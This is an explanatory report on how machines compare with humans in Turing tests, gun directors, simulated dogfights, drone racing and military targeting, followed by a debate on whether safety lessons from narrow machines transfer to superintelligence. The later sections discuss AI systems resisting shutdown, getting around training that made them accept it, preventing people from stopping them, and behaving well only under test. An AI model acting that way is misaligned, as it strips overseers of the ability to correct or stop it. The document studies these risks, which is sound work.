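Five minutes may be too short to find a machine's weaknesses, so Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and 15-minute games. The median conversation had 22 messages. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so comparing GPT-5's score with GPT-4.5's earlier 73% doesn't show the effect of longer games. LLaMa is a better comparison because it had the same persona in both experiments. Its win rate among Prolific participants fell from 65% to 56%, which could be chance or could mean that extra time helps judges a little, though they still couldn't reliably identify it as the machine.

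The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions each on average, so the test was less demanding than its length suggests. Also, 36 games are too few to rule out that judges would be right 60% of the time in the long run.

Rahimov and colleagues think motivation matters as well as time. They point out that Jones and Bergen paid no bonus for correct verdicts and had the same people play both roles. In their own experiment, a language model passed a simple two-minute test with one chat window but failed a stricter one. The stricter test lasted five minutes and had two chat windows, a quiz to remove inattentive participants, and a 50-cent bonus for both the judge and the human player if the judge was right. The researchers changed all of this at once, so it is unclear which change helped the judges.

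They also summarise two studies in which judges caught GPT-4 models far more often. In one, which had no time limit, judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. In the other, they identified ChatGPT-4 in nine out of ten conversations, which lasted about seven minutes each. These results conflict less with Jones and Bergen's than they seem to, because GPT-4o also did badly in San Diego without a persona.

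A harder test is to imitate one person to people who know them. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that imitated one of the researchers, using ten years of the researcher's messages. The judges were friends and colleagues, and each round had a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. Judges picked the system over a friend doing an impression in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20.

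Neither result differs reliably from guessing, but judges who are right three-quarters of the time might also get roughly 13 out of 20. The rules discouraged questions that could easily have exposed an impostor, such as what a friend had given the judge for a birthday.

### What a pass rate measures

These experiments can show whether particular judges, with a given amount of time and evidence, can tell a particular machine from particular people. That is useful, for instance, to anyone worried that scammers will use language models to pose as people. The results are much weaker evidence of how capable the machine is.

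In San Diego, ELIZA scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o can write programs and explain physics and ELIZA can only rearrange what people type. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were right more often than usual when they picked someone as human for not knowing something. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

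Jones and Bergen still doubt that the models passed by superficial tricks alone. A model has to seem more human than about half the people it competes with, and slang won't help if it can't follow the conversation. A pass in a 15-minute test is therefore good evidence that the machine can respond sensibly to much of what a stranger types. But the machine may be capable of more than the test shows because, as Turing saw, it has to hide any ability that would give it away. In the Doom clips, the aimbot that improved players' aim the most was the one that regular players caught every time.

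## How well machines track and aim, and how they have failed

Germany's V-1 flying bombs, which first reached England on 13 June 1944, were close to an ideal target for a gun director. Wiener's predictor had failed largely because pilots change how they fly, but the V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft, full of explosive, that flew at a steady height on a fixed course. Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, wrote in a despatch in The London Gazette (1948) that his gunners had never before had "targets that could not dodge".

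### Guns against flying bombs

The guns still did badly at first. According to *The Flying Bomb*, a chapter of Basil Collier's official history of Britain's defence, they destroyed fewer than a tenth of the bombs that the defences observed in the first five weeks. The bombs crossed the coast at about 340 miles per hour, two or three thousand feet up, which was too high for the light guns and too low for the heavy ones. They crossed the heavy guns' field of fire before the crews could use the radar and predictor and then turn the guns by hand. Hills near the radar sets produced confusing echoes, and gunners had to stop firing when a British fighter chased a bomb into their area.

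In mid-July Hill moved the guns to the south coast, where they had a clear view over the sea and a zone that fighters could not enter. That summer the crews also received guns turned by electric motors, the American SCR-584 radar, the No. 10 Predictor (the British name for the M9), and shells with proximity fuses, which explode when they come near something. General Frederick Pile, who commanded the guns, wrote in his despatch in The Gazette that the SCR-584 was the first radar in action to keep following a target automatically once it had found one. Duncan Sandys, who chaired the government's committee on the bombs, later announced that the guns had shot down 17% of the bombs that entered their zone in the first week after the move and 74% in the last week (*FLYING BOMB ATTACKS*, Otago Daily Times).

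An appendix to the official history, *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, covers the whole campaign. The percentages below are shares of all bombs the defences observed. The counts are rounded because guns and fighters sometimes shared credit for a bomb.

| Period | Bombs observed | Shot down by guns | Shot down by fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 15 July 1944 | 2,934 | 261 (9%) | 924 (32%) |
| 16 July to 5 September 1944 | 3,791 | 1,199 (32%) | 847 (22%) |
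| 16 September 1944 to 14 January 1945 | 638 | 332 (52%) | 72 (11%) |
| 3 to 29 March 1945 | 125 | 87 (70%) | 4 (3%) |

The guns' 32% for the second period is far below Sandys's 74% because it averages seven weeks and includes bombs that never reached the guns. In the first five weeks, fighter pilots shot down more than three times as many bombs as the guns did, although the gunners already had radar and older predictors. That comparison is a little unfair to the gunners, because in perfect weather the rules prohibited gunfire and left the bombs to the fighters.

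It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the new gun director, the M9, and how much came from the proximity fuse. With older shells, the crew set a time fuse before firing, using one of the three numbers the M9 calculated. A shell travelling at 500 metres per second covers 50 metres in a tenth of a second, so even a small timing error could waste it. A proximity fuse contains a radio transmitter and sets off the shell when it detects a strong enough echo. The crew no longer needed the M9's fuse setting, but the M9 still had to aim the gun so that the shell passed close to the bomb.

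The nearest measurement of the fuse's own effect comes from the US Navy. Naval Gazing (2020) reports that in 1943 its five-inch guns needed 155 rounds per aircraft with proximity fuses and 508 with time fuses, so each shell was about 3.3 times as effective. In the first week on the English coast, 83% of the bombs survived the guns. If every shell had been 3.3 times as effective, about 54% (0.83<sup>3.3</sup>) would have survived and the guns would have shot down 46%. To shoot down 74%, the guns would have needed shells about seven times as effective, or to fire more of them.

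On this estimate, the fuse explains much of the improvement, leaving a factor of about two for the M9, the radar, the powered guns and the crews' extra practice. The estimate is very rough because it assumes that the crews fired the same number of shells at each bomb throughout and had no proximity fuses in the first week. The Navy's figure also rose to 421 rounds per aircraft in 1944, mainly because ships began firing earlier, so the fuse's advantage depended heavily on how people used it. Hill thought the new radar and predictors contributed "very largely" to the guns' success, but said crews needed intensive training before they could use them on any scale.

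The V-1 figures show that crews with better machines, in a better location, did much better than crews with worse machines. Nobody tested the M9 against a crew aiming by eye, so the figures can't show that it was superhuman.

### A simulated dogfight

In August 2020 DARPA, the American military's research agency, matched a computer program against an experienced F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights. The program, from the small contractor Heron Systems, won 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the contest. C4ISRNET reports that the pilot, call sign Banger, had graduated from the US Air Force's highly selective weapons instructor course. He flew with a virtual-reality headset and joystick, and the Center for Public Integrity reports that he never fired a shot.

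The conditions of the fights explain the program's five wins over Banger better than luck does, since an equally good program would have won all five only one time in 32. Aviation Week's *DARPA* explains that the program had perfect information about its own aircraft and its opponent's. The M9 had to estimate an aircraft's position and speed from imperfect readings, a step Heron's program could skip. Fortune (2020) names accurate gunnery as one of the program's strengths, but anyone's aim would improve if they always knew the target's exact position and speed.

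Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who oversaw the work at DARPA, said the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone. In the simulator, the program had 213 kills and 16 losses against other companies' programs, so a human pilot with more than five attempts might also have found a way to beat it.

### Drone racing

Drone races take place in real air, with real sensors. Human pilots steer their drones through a series of gates, wearing headsets that show video from a camera on the drone. An autonomous drone must calculate its position from its camera and motion sensors, so its task is a little like that of a shell with a camera and steering.

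*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced three human champions around a 75-metre lap with seven gates. The pilots had a week to practise. Swift won 15 of the 25 races, which is weak evidence that it was the better racer, because an evenly matched drone would win at least that many about one time in five. More impressively, its fastest race was half a second quicker than any pilot's.

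Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. At 20 metres per second, a drone travels 3.6 metres in the extra 180 milliseconds. Swift could also measure its own acceleration, which the pilots could not feel because they were not on board. The pilots had one technical advantage, a camera that refreshed four times as often. Kaufmann and colleagues had used an external motion-capture system to record Swift's errors on the same track, and trained it in a simulation that included those errors.

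Swift did not take its opponent into account and flew equally hard whether it was ahead or behind. Of its ten losses, four came from collisions with the other drone, four from hitting a gate, and two from being slower. A change in the lighting could make it fail. It also could not recover from a crash, whereas the pilots could hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still worked.

Later teams tried to do without the motion-capture system. Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) say in *On Your Own* that their drone matched professional pilots on a track without motion capture. That overstates the drone's performance, because by their own figures the human's best lap was 5.04 seconds and the drone's was 5.60, and the human won the head-to-head race.

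A drone from Delft University of Technology did better in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers supplied the hardware, allowed only one camera and banned external tracking. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament over two laps of eleven gates. It finished the quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and the semi-final in 16.59 seconds, and its opponent failed to finish either race. Neither drone finished the final. The Delft drone never beat a pilot who completed the course, but it was clearly faster. The two pilots it met in the later rounds had finished other heats, and neither took less than 19.71 seconds. Chasing a faster machine may have led the pilots to make mistakes.

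The Delft drone tracked its own position with a Kalman filter, which works like the alpha-beta filter but keeps recalculating how much of each error to correct. In hard turns the drone shook so violently that its accelerometer reached its limit and gave very wrong readings, and with one of its controllers it crashed in two of four flights. The team then changed the filter to ignore those readings and use a model of how the drone should be moving. The drone completed all three remaining flights with that controller.

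A small neural network, with three layers of 64 artificial neurons, turned the position estimate into motor commands. A network this simple flew faster than a world champion, which is remarkable but also suggests that the task was narrow. The vision software needed rectangular gates, while people adapt to other shapes without training. The drone also could not detect other drones, and it flew into one in a separate four-drone race.

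*An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported the 2025 victory in October 2026. By then a human had already won the next season's final. In January 2026 the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute 5–4. The institute's drone had recorded the championship's fastest autonomous lap, 12.032 seconds, according to Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI*. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* describes Kim as often letting the drone lead early, flying clean lines and waiting for it to crash. In the deciding heat it clipped a gate and could not recover. A 5–4 score is very little evidence of which was better overall, but the result suggests that "superhuman" is right for these drones' lap times and premature for racing, which also requires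 not crashing.

### Recognising targets in pictures

Designers of racing drones know in advance what a gate looks like. Military systems often have to find the target first, which soldiers did for the M9. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to do some of this work with image recognition, which picks out people, vehicles and buildings in drone and satellite images.

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* puts Maven's accuracy at about 80% a week after combat trials began. In a comparison Bloomberg published in 2024, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and around 30% in snow. The Kyiv Independent's summary of Bloomberg's reporting said the technology was improving but still had a long way to go. The 80% and 60% figures come from different tests with different objects, so they don't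 show that Maven got worse. Neither figure measures how often Maven mistook something harmless for a target, which matters at least as much as how many tanks it missed.

On the published evidence, Maven was worse than people at recognising a tank, and much worse in bad weather. Like the M9, it was superhuman at only part of its job, in Maven's case getting through enormous numbers of pictures. The Modern War Institute (2026), at the US Military Academy, likewise writes that such algorithms can exceed human capacities in scale but not necessarily in accuracy.

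The snow figure also shows why one accuracy score is not enough. An algorithm trained mostly on clear pictures may do well when tested on them and badly in a winter war. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, argues that the US Department of Defense lacks the tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be. If so, commanders may discover such a weakness only after they have started relying on the system.

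### Language models inside a targeting system

Maven has grown into the Maven Smart System, a platform that gathers intelligence from many sources and displays it together. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that vision models label possible targets in live video and that people can check the labels. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson found that American forces in the Middle East fed the system data from 179 sources in 2024.

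More recently the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. According to GZERO Media (2026), which interviewed Manson, this raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. AI also speeds up finding and locating a target before anyone authorises a strike.

These additions make it harder to call a targeting system narrow. Maven's vision models are narrow, since engineers trained them to recognise a limited set of objects, but Claude can also write a sonnet or explain a contract. The combined system still does a small set of jobs, though one of its parts has abilities that nobody built for targeting. That part can also fail in ways a gun director could not, such as misreading an intelligence report or writing a convincing summary of something that never happened.

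The figure of 5,000 measures speed and doesn't show how many of the targets were correct. If a person spent one minute checking each target, 1,000 targets would take about 17 hours of work and 5,000 about 83. Manson says commanders officially make the final decision, but the process now moves so fast that their ability to cross-check it is "quietly eroding". CSIS is more optimistic and says the system can speed up decisions without sacrificing "analytical rigor or judgment quality". That could be true if the military has added enough people to check the targets, but nobody has published error rates that would show whether it has.

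Lawfare's July 2026 review of Manson's book says that Maven's software reportedly supported American forces in the war against Iran and in the capture of Venezuela's president. The introduction to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast interview (Bateman and Manson, 2026), says that key details of the AI's role in Iran remain largely hidden from the public. Outsiders therefore know less about how often Maven is wrong in a war than about how a racing drone lost to Minchan Kim.

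### The Vincennes

Two older cases are much better documented because people died and governments investigated. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system of radars, computers and missiles could track many aircraft at once. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

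Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's inquiry, compared what the crew believed with the data recorded by the ship's computers. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily on a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code. It was at about 12,000 feet and 380 knots when the captain fired. Crew members remembered it at about 7,800 feet, descending and speeding up. One of them had also reported a military code associated with F-14s. The airliner had sent no such code, and Fogarty suspected that the operator had left his equipment pointed at the airliner's departure airport, where it could have picked up a military aircraft.

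Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time, and its crew had been warned to expect F-14s. The airliner did not answer the crew's radio calls. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after learning about the aircraft.

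Aegis tracked the airliner almost perfectly, but the crew misidentified it, and the ship's displays contributed to the error. The large screens that the officers watched did not show altitude. To find out whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to compare a series of numbers on a small display, and in the middle of a battle the officers relied on what others called out. The inquiry recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude more clearly.

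The recordings show what the computer measured but not what the men saw or thought, so Fogarty had to work that out from interviews with people who by then knew they had helped kill 290 civilians. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat, though his ship was not in a gun battle. His judgment also supports Fogarty's view that a calmer crew could have read the situation correctly.

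### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American air-defence system Patriot mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. Its radar tracks an object, and its computer classifies the object by comparing its speed and path with a set of rules. On 23 March a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado jet returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew fired and killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The next day another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

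The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado put much of the blame on the classification rules. The rules were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, instead of just the few that Iraq might have had, and a jet descending towards its base matched them. The battery sent the Tornado a signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because of a fault on the aircraft. The battery's crew also could not see what other radars were tracking, because their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States.

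The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when it changed course. But waiting would have been dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for their radar.

Rogers's crew should have relied more on their computer's numbers, but the Patriot crew trusted a computer label they should have doubted. General advice to trust machines more, or to trust them less, would therefore have prevented one of these disasters and made the other more likely. Both crews needed a quick way to check a particular claim, such as an altitude trend on a large screen or a second radar's view of the Tornado.

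In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's record. It judged the system's defence against nine Iraqi ballistic missiles a substantial success, but criticised how the system identified friendly aircraft and shared information with other units. It also found that Patriot was largely automatic, which suited defending against many missiles at once, and recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

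The task force pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions, so there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, even a very good classifier raises mostly false alarms. If Patriot had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile (an invented error rate), it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine true ones. The same classifier would have looked almost perfect in a test where half the targets were missiles.

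Patriot's real error rate is unknown. The three incidents amount to about one for every 14,000 flights, but the computer probably misclassified friendly aircraft more often than that. When an operator noticed the mistake, or the computer corrected it before anyone fired, there was no accident to investigate.

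## Arguments over whether safety work on narrow machines applies to superintelligence

Norbert Wiener, who had tried to predict the paths of aircraft during the Second World War, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, May 1960) that machines can be dangerous without being more intelligent than people. His main example was a program that played checkers. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the program, replied in *Science* that September that Wiener had misunderstood what machines are.

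### Wiener's warning

Wiener pointed out that machines can outdo people at some tasks by being far faster and more precise, even if they don't surpass people in intelligence. People may not understand how a machine did a task until long after it has finished, when criticism is useless. He compared this to a car hitting a wall before its driver can react to seeing it.

The simplest game-playing programs score each possible move using fixed weights for features such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. Samuel's program also reviewed finished games and changed its weights to favour whatever had led to wins. Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc* (1964) gives 10:3:2 and 9:4:4 as possible weights for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces. In an invented example, one move gains 2 points for command, while another gains 2 for mobility and 3 for pieces. The command move scores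 higher under the first weights, 20 to 12, but lower under the second, 18 to 20. The program would therefore change its move although nobody had specified what to do in that position.

Samuel's checkers program could beat him after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. He exaggerated, because Samuel could still switch the computer off, and losing at checkers did him no harm.

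Wiener was more worried about nuclear war, and thought it quite possible that learning machines would help decide when to launch missiles. Hong (2004) explains in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that a president who sent bombers had two or three hours before they passed the point of no return, but would have only a few minutes to decide whether to fire missiles, and could not recall them.

Programmers would have to train a machine for this job on war games, because humanity would probably not survive enough real nuclear wars to train it. Wiener warned that if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

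This would be a specification failure, and Wiener's bottle factory is a simpler example. Its owner programs it to produce as many bottles as possible, and goes bankrupt because he finds out six months too late that nobody will buy them. The factory runs slowly enough for someone to stop it, but the owner doesn't know that he should. Wiener compared people in his position to patients with a form of ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because they can't feel where their limbs are.

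The danger Wiener described therefore arises when the purpose people put into a machine differs from what they want and they also can't correct the machine in time, either because it is too fast or because they lack information. If the owner had seen the unsold bottles piling up, he would have wasted only a few weeks' production.

### Samuel's reply

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* has a long extract from the reply. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He said its apparent intentions are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions derived from those by rules the programmer wrote. Anyone who disagreed, he said, must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* shows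 that a newspaper presented this in 1960 as IBM experts assuring the public that electronic brains would not take over.

Samuel told Fortune magazine that the program beat him only because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years (Burck, 1964, *Will the computer outwit man?*). He said programs might one day change their own rules or design more powerful machines, but people would first have to show them how. He argued that people would need to understand more than the machines did to do that, so they would stay in charge.

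Samuel was right that his program had no will, but the bottle factory has no will either, and its owner still went bankrupt after instructing it to make bottles. Samuel's reply does not address Wiener's warning that a programmer's intentions "as specified in advance", in Samuel's phrase, can differ from what the programmer actually intended.

Samuel's claim that nothing comes out unless someone put it in is also ambiguous. He put in the rules for learning but not the moves. Wiener answered in 1964 that if Samuel had foreseen everything the program would learn, he should have been able to beat it easily. Wiener reported that Samuel did win after more instruction and practice, whereas Burck wrote in the same year that the program still beat him consistently. Both agree that for a time Samuel could not beat it. Good (1962) had already remarked that the cliché about computers doing only what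 people program them to do was becoming less convincing, now that they could play checkers and prove simple theorems.

The "subsidiary intentions" in Samuel's reply weaken his position further. A program that learns chess with winning as its only goal may learn to protect its queen, because players who lose their queen usually lose the game. A much more capable machine with the goal of making bottles might calculate that it would make fewer if someone switched it off. Keeping itself switched on would then be a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense. Samuel explains where such an intention would come from but gives no reason to think it would be harmless.

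Samuel has a better case against another of Wiener's arguments, which compares machines to slaves. Wiener wrote that people want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, and that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master. But the Greek had interests of his own before anyone enslaved him, whereas a machine need not have any. The comparison shows only what might happen if a machine acquired some.

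Samuel made an exception for a machine as complex as the brain, which he thought might act independently of people, but he guessed that building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck adds that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. This is a mistake, because the article's own figures of 10 billion cells and an average of 100 connections each give a cost of about $10 billion.

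Samuel also assumed that people would have to understand thinking before they could build a machine that did it, and that this understanding would keep them in control. Engineers have since built more capable machines without it. They train large neural networks by letting a computer adjust billions of numbers until the results improve, and they often can't explain how the finished network reaches its answers.

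Samuel never accepted Wiener's fears. In draft comments on a paper Wiener had written in the early 1950s, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with automation "almost paranoid" and accused Wiener's followers of blaming computers for human failings. But he agreed with Wiener's earlier view that machines were dangerous as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". The bottle factory, whose owner would go bankrupt no matter who was to blame, fits that description well. Samuel would have blamed the owner, and Wiener might have agreed.

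### Checking a machine case by case

Even if Wiener was right that simple machines and very capable ones share a danger, the methods that keep simple machines safe might not work on a superintelligence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give one reason in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which is that these methods depend on designers anticipating what could go wrong. Engineers who design a nuclear reactor anticipate failures, such as a broken valve or an overheating core, and make sure none of them leads to a catastrophe. The designer of a toaster does the same for bread, but a cloth put in the toaster may catch fire because the designer didn't have cloth in mind.

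The M9 gun director was a machine of this kind. An engineer could check its arithmetic by trying 20 values for each of the six numbers that give an aircraft's position and velocity in three dimensions. A modern computer checking 1,000 cases a second would finish all 20<sup>6</sup>, or 64 million, in about 18 hours. But the check would cover only the variables the engineer thought to include. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 lacked a radio link to other radars, and no test of positions and speeds would have covered that.

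Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the chess machine Deep Blue as an example of a narrow machine that engineers could not check this way. Its programmers could not have listed a good move for every position, because there are far too many positions. Even if they had, the machine would have played no better than they did, and they could not have beaten Kasparov. They had to give up predicting its moves and rely on a justified belief that those moves would tend to lead to a win.

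That was enough for chess, where the rules are fixed, the winner is clear, and a bad move does no damage outside the game. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a general AI would act in thousands of settings, including some that no one has encountered, so its makers could not write down the right behaviour for each one. They would instead have to require something like "do nothing whose consequences harm people", which a machine can follow only if it works out the consequences of its own actions. Engineers could no longer check its behaviour in advance, so they would need to check its goals.

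Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare this to an engineer who promises that his aeroplane will be very safe but admits that he has no idea how it will fly, and that it might flap its wings or fill itself with helium. They accept that this sounds bad but say it is hard to see what other guarantee anyone could give.

A list of tested situations would probably not be enough to ensure that a superintelligence is safe, but some safety methods for narrow machines may still apply. Deep Blue's programmers could tolerate not knowing its next move partly because it could only propose chess moves. Limiting what a machine can affect is an ordinary engineering method that doesn't require predicting each action. Whether it would work on a superintelligence depends on whether the limits would hold and whether people would be willing to keep them.

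### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, thinks safety methods that work on weaker systems will fail at the worst time. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he predicts that an AI will at some point become able to master subjects far outside its training, such as physics and psychology, but will not stay aligned, meaning that it will no longer pursue what its makers intend. He calls this the sharp left turn.

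Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems follow instructions in plain English, let certain characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions correctly. The company decides that alignment was easy. Then one system's abilities spread far beyond the games. It can still judge situations accurately, but the training that made it accept being shut down no longer works.

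He expects this difference because accurate thinking is useful for almost everything. Many kinds of training therefore teach the same thinking skills, much as counting apples and counting coins both teach arithmetic. Nothing similar pushes a system towards the goals its makers intended. Staying switched on also helps with nearly any goal, so a system that reasons well has an incentive to get around the training that made it accept shutdown.

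His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which served that end well enough at the time. When people became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms instead of trying to have as many descendants as possible.

Evolution is a single example, and it differs from AI development in many ways. One commenter on the post asked which differences Soares thought mattered most, and whether raising a child might also count as a real example of developing an intelligence. Children do not usually abandon everything their parents taught them when they get good at physics, though they start with far more in common with their parents than an AI has with its makers. Another commenter pointed out that evolution selects behaviour directly, while engineers can give an AI a separate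 model of the world, a goal and a planner. The commenter thought this should help alignment carry over, but not nearly enough to solve the problem.

The commenter who raised the example of children also questioned whether skill at science and stubborn pursuit of a goal must develop together. Matter and energy are the same thing at a deep level, but learning to use huge amounts of energy did not enable people to create huge amounts of matter. An AI could likewise become an excellent scientist well before it became the kind of agent that resists shutdown. People would then have time to use the AI, including for alignment research.

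*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the dispute, also presents the opposite case, that alignment carries over further than abilities do. One argument for this is that recognising a good result is often easier than producing one, as when people who can't cook a good meal can still recognise one. The review attributes the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how much people supervise the AI and how much it does on its own. Its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

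Soares's prediction is hard to test in advance. He says people have already seen most of the early evidence he expects, so those who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late. He also says he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but doesn't say which. The prediction could still be true, but confidence in it has to rest on the reasoning about goals and the comparison with evolution, and neither is strong enough to make it more than a serious possibility.

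A targeting system can't take a sharp left turn. The small network that steered the racing drone in Abu Dhabi would never learn psychology, however long its makers trained it, so its safety record is no evidence either way about what happens when a system's abilities spread to new subjects. But Soares's argument applies to every system that hasn't yet made the turn, including language models that can discuss psychology fluently. Anyone who dismisses lessons from gun directors because they haven't made the turn should be nearly as doubtful about lessons from today's chatbots.

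### Shared mechanisms

People who think safety work on narrow machines applies to superintelligence usually argue from what causes failures. A specification failure requires a system that effectively pursues an objective different from what people want, and such a system need not be generally intelligent. Wiener's wartime predictor was one example, and a superintelligence with a badly chosen objective would be another.

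Unlike Wiener's predictor, a superintelligence would probably understand what its makers meant. That would help only if its objective gave it a reason to act on what they meant. Similarly, a tax lawyer may understand what a legislature intended and still use the loophole.

Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, studied another mechanism that narrow machines and superintelligence share. In 2016 he argued that people assessing an autonomous weapon should consider how much damage it could do before a person could correct it, as well as how often it would fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a battery mistakes friendly aircraft for missiles and fires every 10 seconds, and its operator needs two minutes to notice. It will fire 12 times in those two minutes. If the operator has to approve each shot, the same error might destroy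 only one aircraft. But that assumes the operator has enough time and information to judge the shot, which the Patriot crew in 2003 did not have.

Scharre also relied on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought serious accidents were bound to happen in systems with many parts that affect one another quickly and in unexpected ways. No test programme can try every combination. Autonomous weapons add a further risk because copies of the same program share its flaws, so 50 copies that receive the same data in a confusing situation will all make the same mistake, whereas 50 gunners will make different ones.

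Scharre was writing about weapons, but his reasoning doesn't depend on the machine being narrow. A superintelligence could act faster than a missile battery, in more places at once, and its makers could copy it as easily as any other software. His remedy, a person who can stop the machine, is harder to extend to a superintelligence because it works only if the machine doesn't prevent that person from stopping it. A missile battery doesn't plan ahead to do that, but a superintelligence might.

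In 1964, Wiener noted a related limit of fail-safe design, in which engineers might, for example, build a pump to empty itself rather than explode if it breaks down. He thought such design was useful against a danger people understood but of very little value against one they had not recognised. By that reasoning, experience with narrow machines should help most with dangers that those machines have already revealed.

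### Superintelligence made of bounded services

These arguments mostly assume that a superintelligence would be one system with its own goal. In 2019, Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI could instead reach superintelligent ability through a large collection of services, each with a limited job. One might design proteins, another translate documents and another look for errors in software. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do almost anything without containing a single agent that pursued goals of its own.

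If Drexler is right, safety work on narrow machines applies much more directly to superintelligence. Engineers could limit each service to one task, a budget and a deadline, use one service to check another's work, and leave people to choose between the plans the services propose. A service that designs bridges would have no more reason to resist being switched off at the end of a job than a gun director does.

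However, people might not build AI this way. A single system that can do a whole job is convenient, and competing companies and armies may not want to wait for people to choose between plans. The American military has already added a general language model to Maven. Drexler could reply that a general model can still have a bounded role, such as summarising reports. Whether the role stays bounded depends on what else the system lets the model do, not on how much the model knows.

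Safe parts also don't guarantee a safe whole. The radar and computers on the USS Vincennes tracked an Iranian airliner correctly, but the ship still shot it down. A collection of services could fail without any of them having a hidden goal. If a job passes through 100 services that are each right 99.9% of the time, and their errors are independent and uncorrected, the job comes out right only about 90% of the time.

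### The mechanisms compared

How much safety work on narrow machines applies to superintelligence depends on which failure people are trying to prevent. The table covers six failures separately. "Targeting system" here means one that doesn't contain a general language model.

| Mechanism | Can a targeting system exhibit it? | How it might look in a superintelligence | What is likely to transfer |
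|---|---|---|---|
| Specification failure | Yes. Wiener's predictor was built to minimise squared error, not to score hits | The same gap, with far more ways to exploit it | The danger, and some methods for finding bad objectives |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Yes. Maven recognised about 30% of tanks in snow | Fewer simple mistakes, but many more situations nobody has tested | The danger, and the habit of testing in varied conditions |
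| Speed beyond supervision | Yes. A Patriot crew had about a minute to decide | Fast action on many tasks at once | The danger, and limits on action if the system can't get around them |
| Operator over-trust | Yes, although the fault lies with the crew and its training | People accept answers they are unable to check | The danger, and much of what is known about training and displays |
| Awareness of being tested | No, though people could program it to detect a test | Good behaviour in tests and different behaviour afterwards | Very little |
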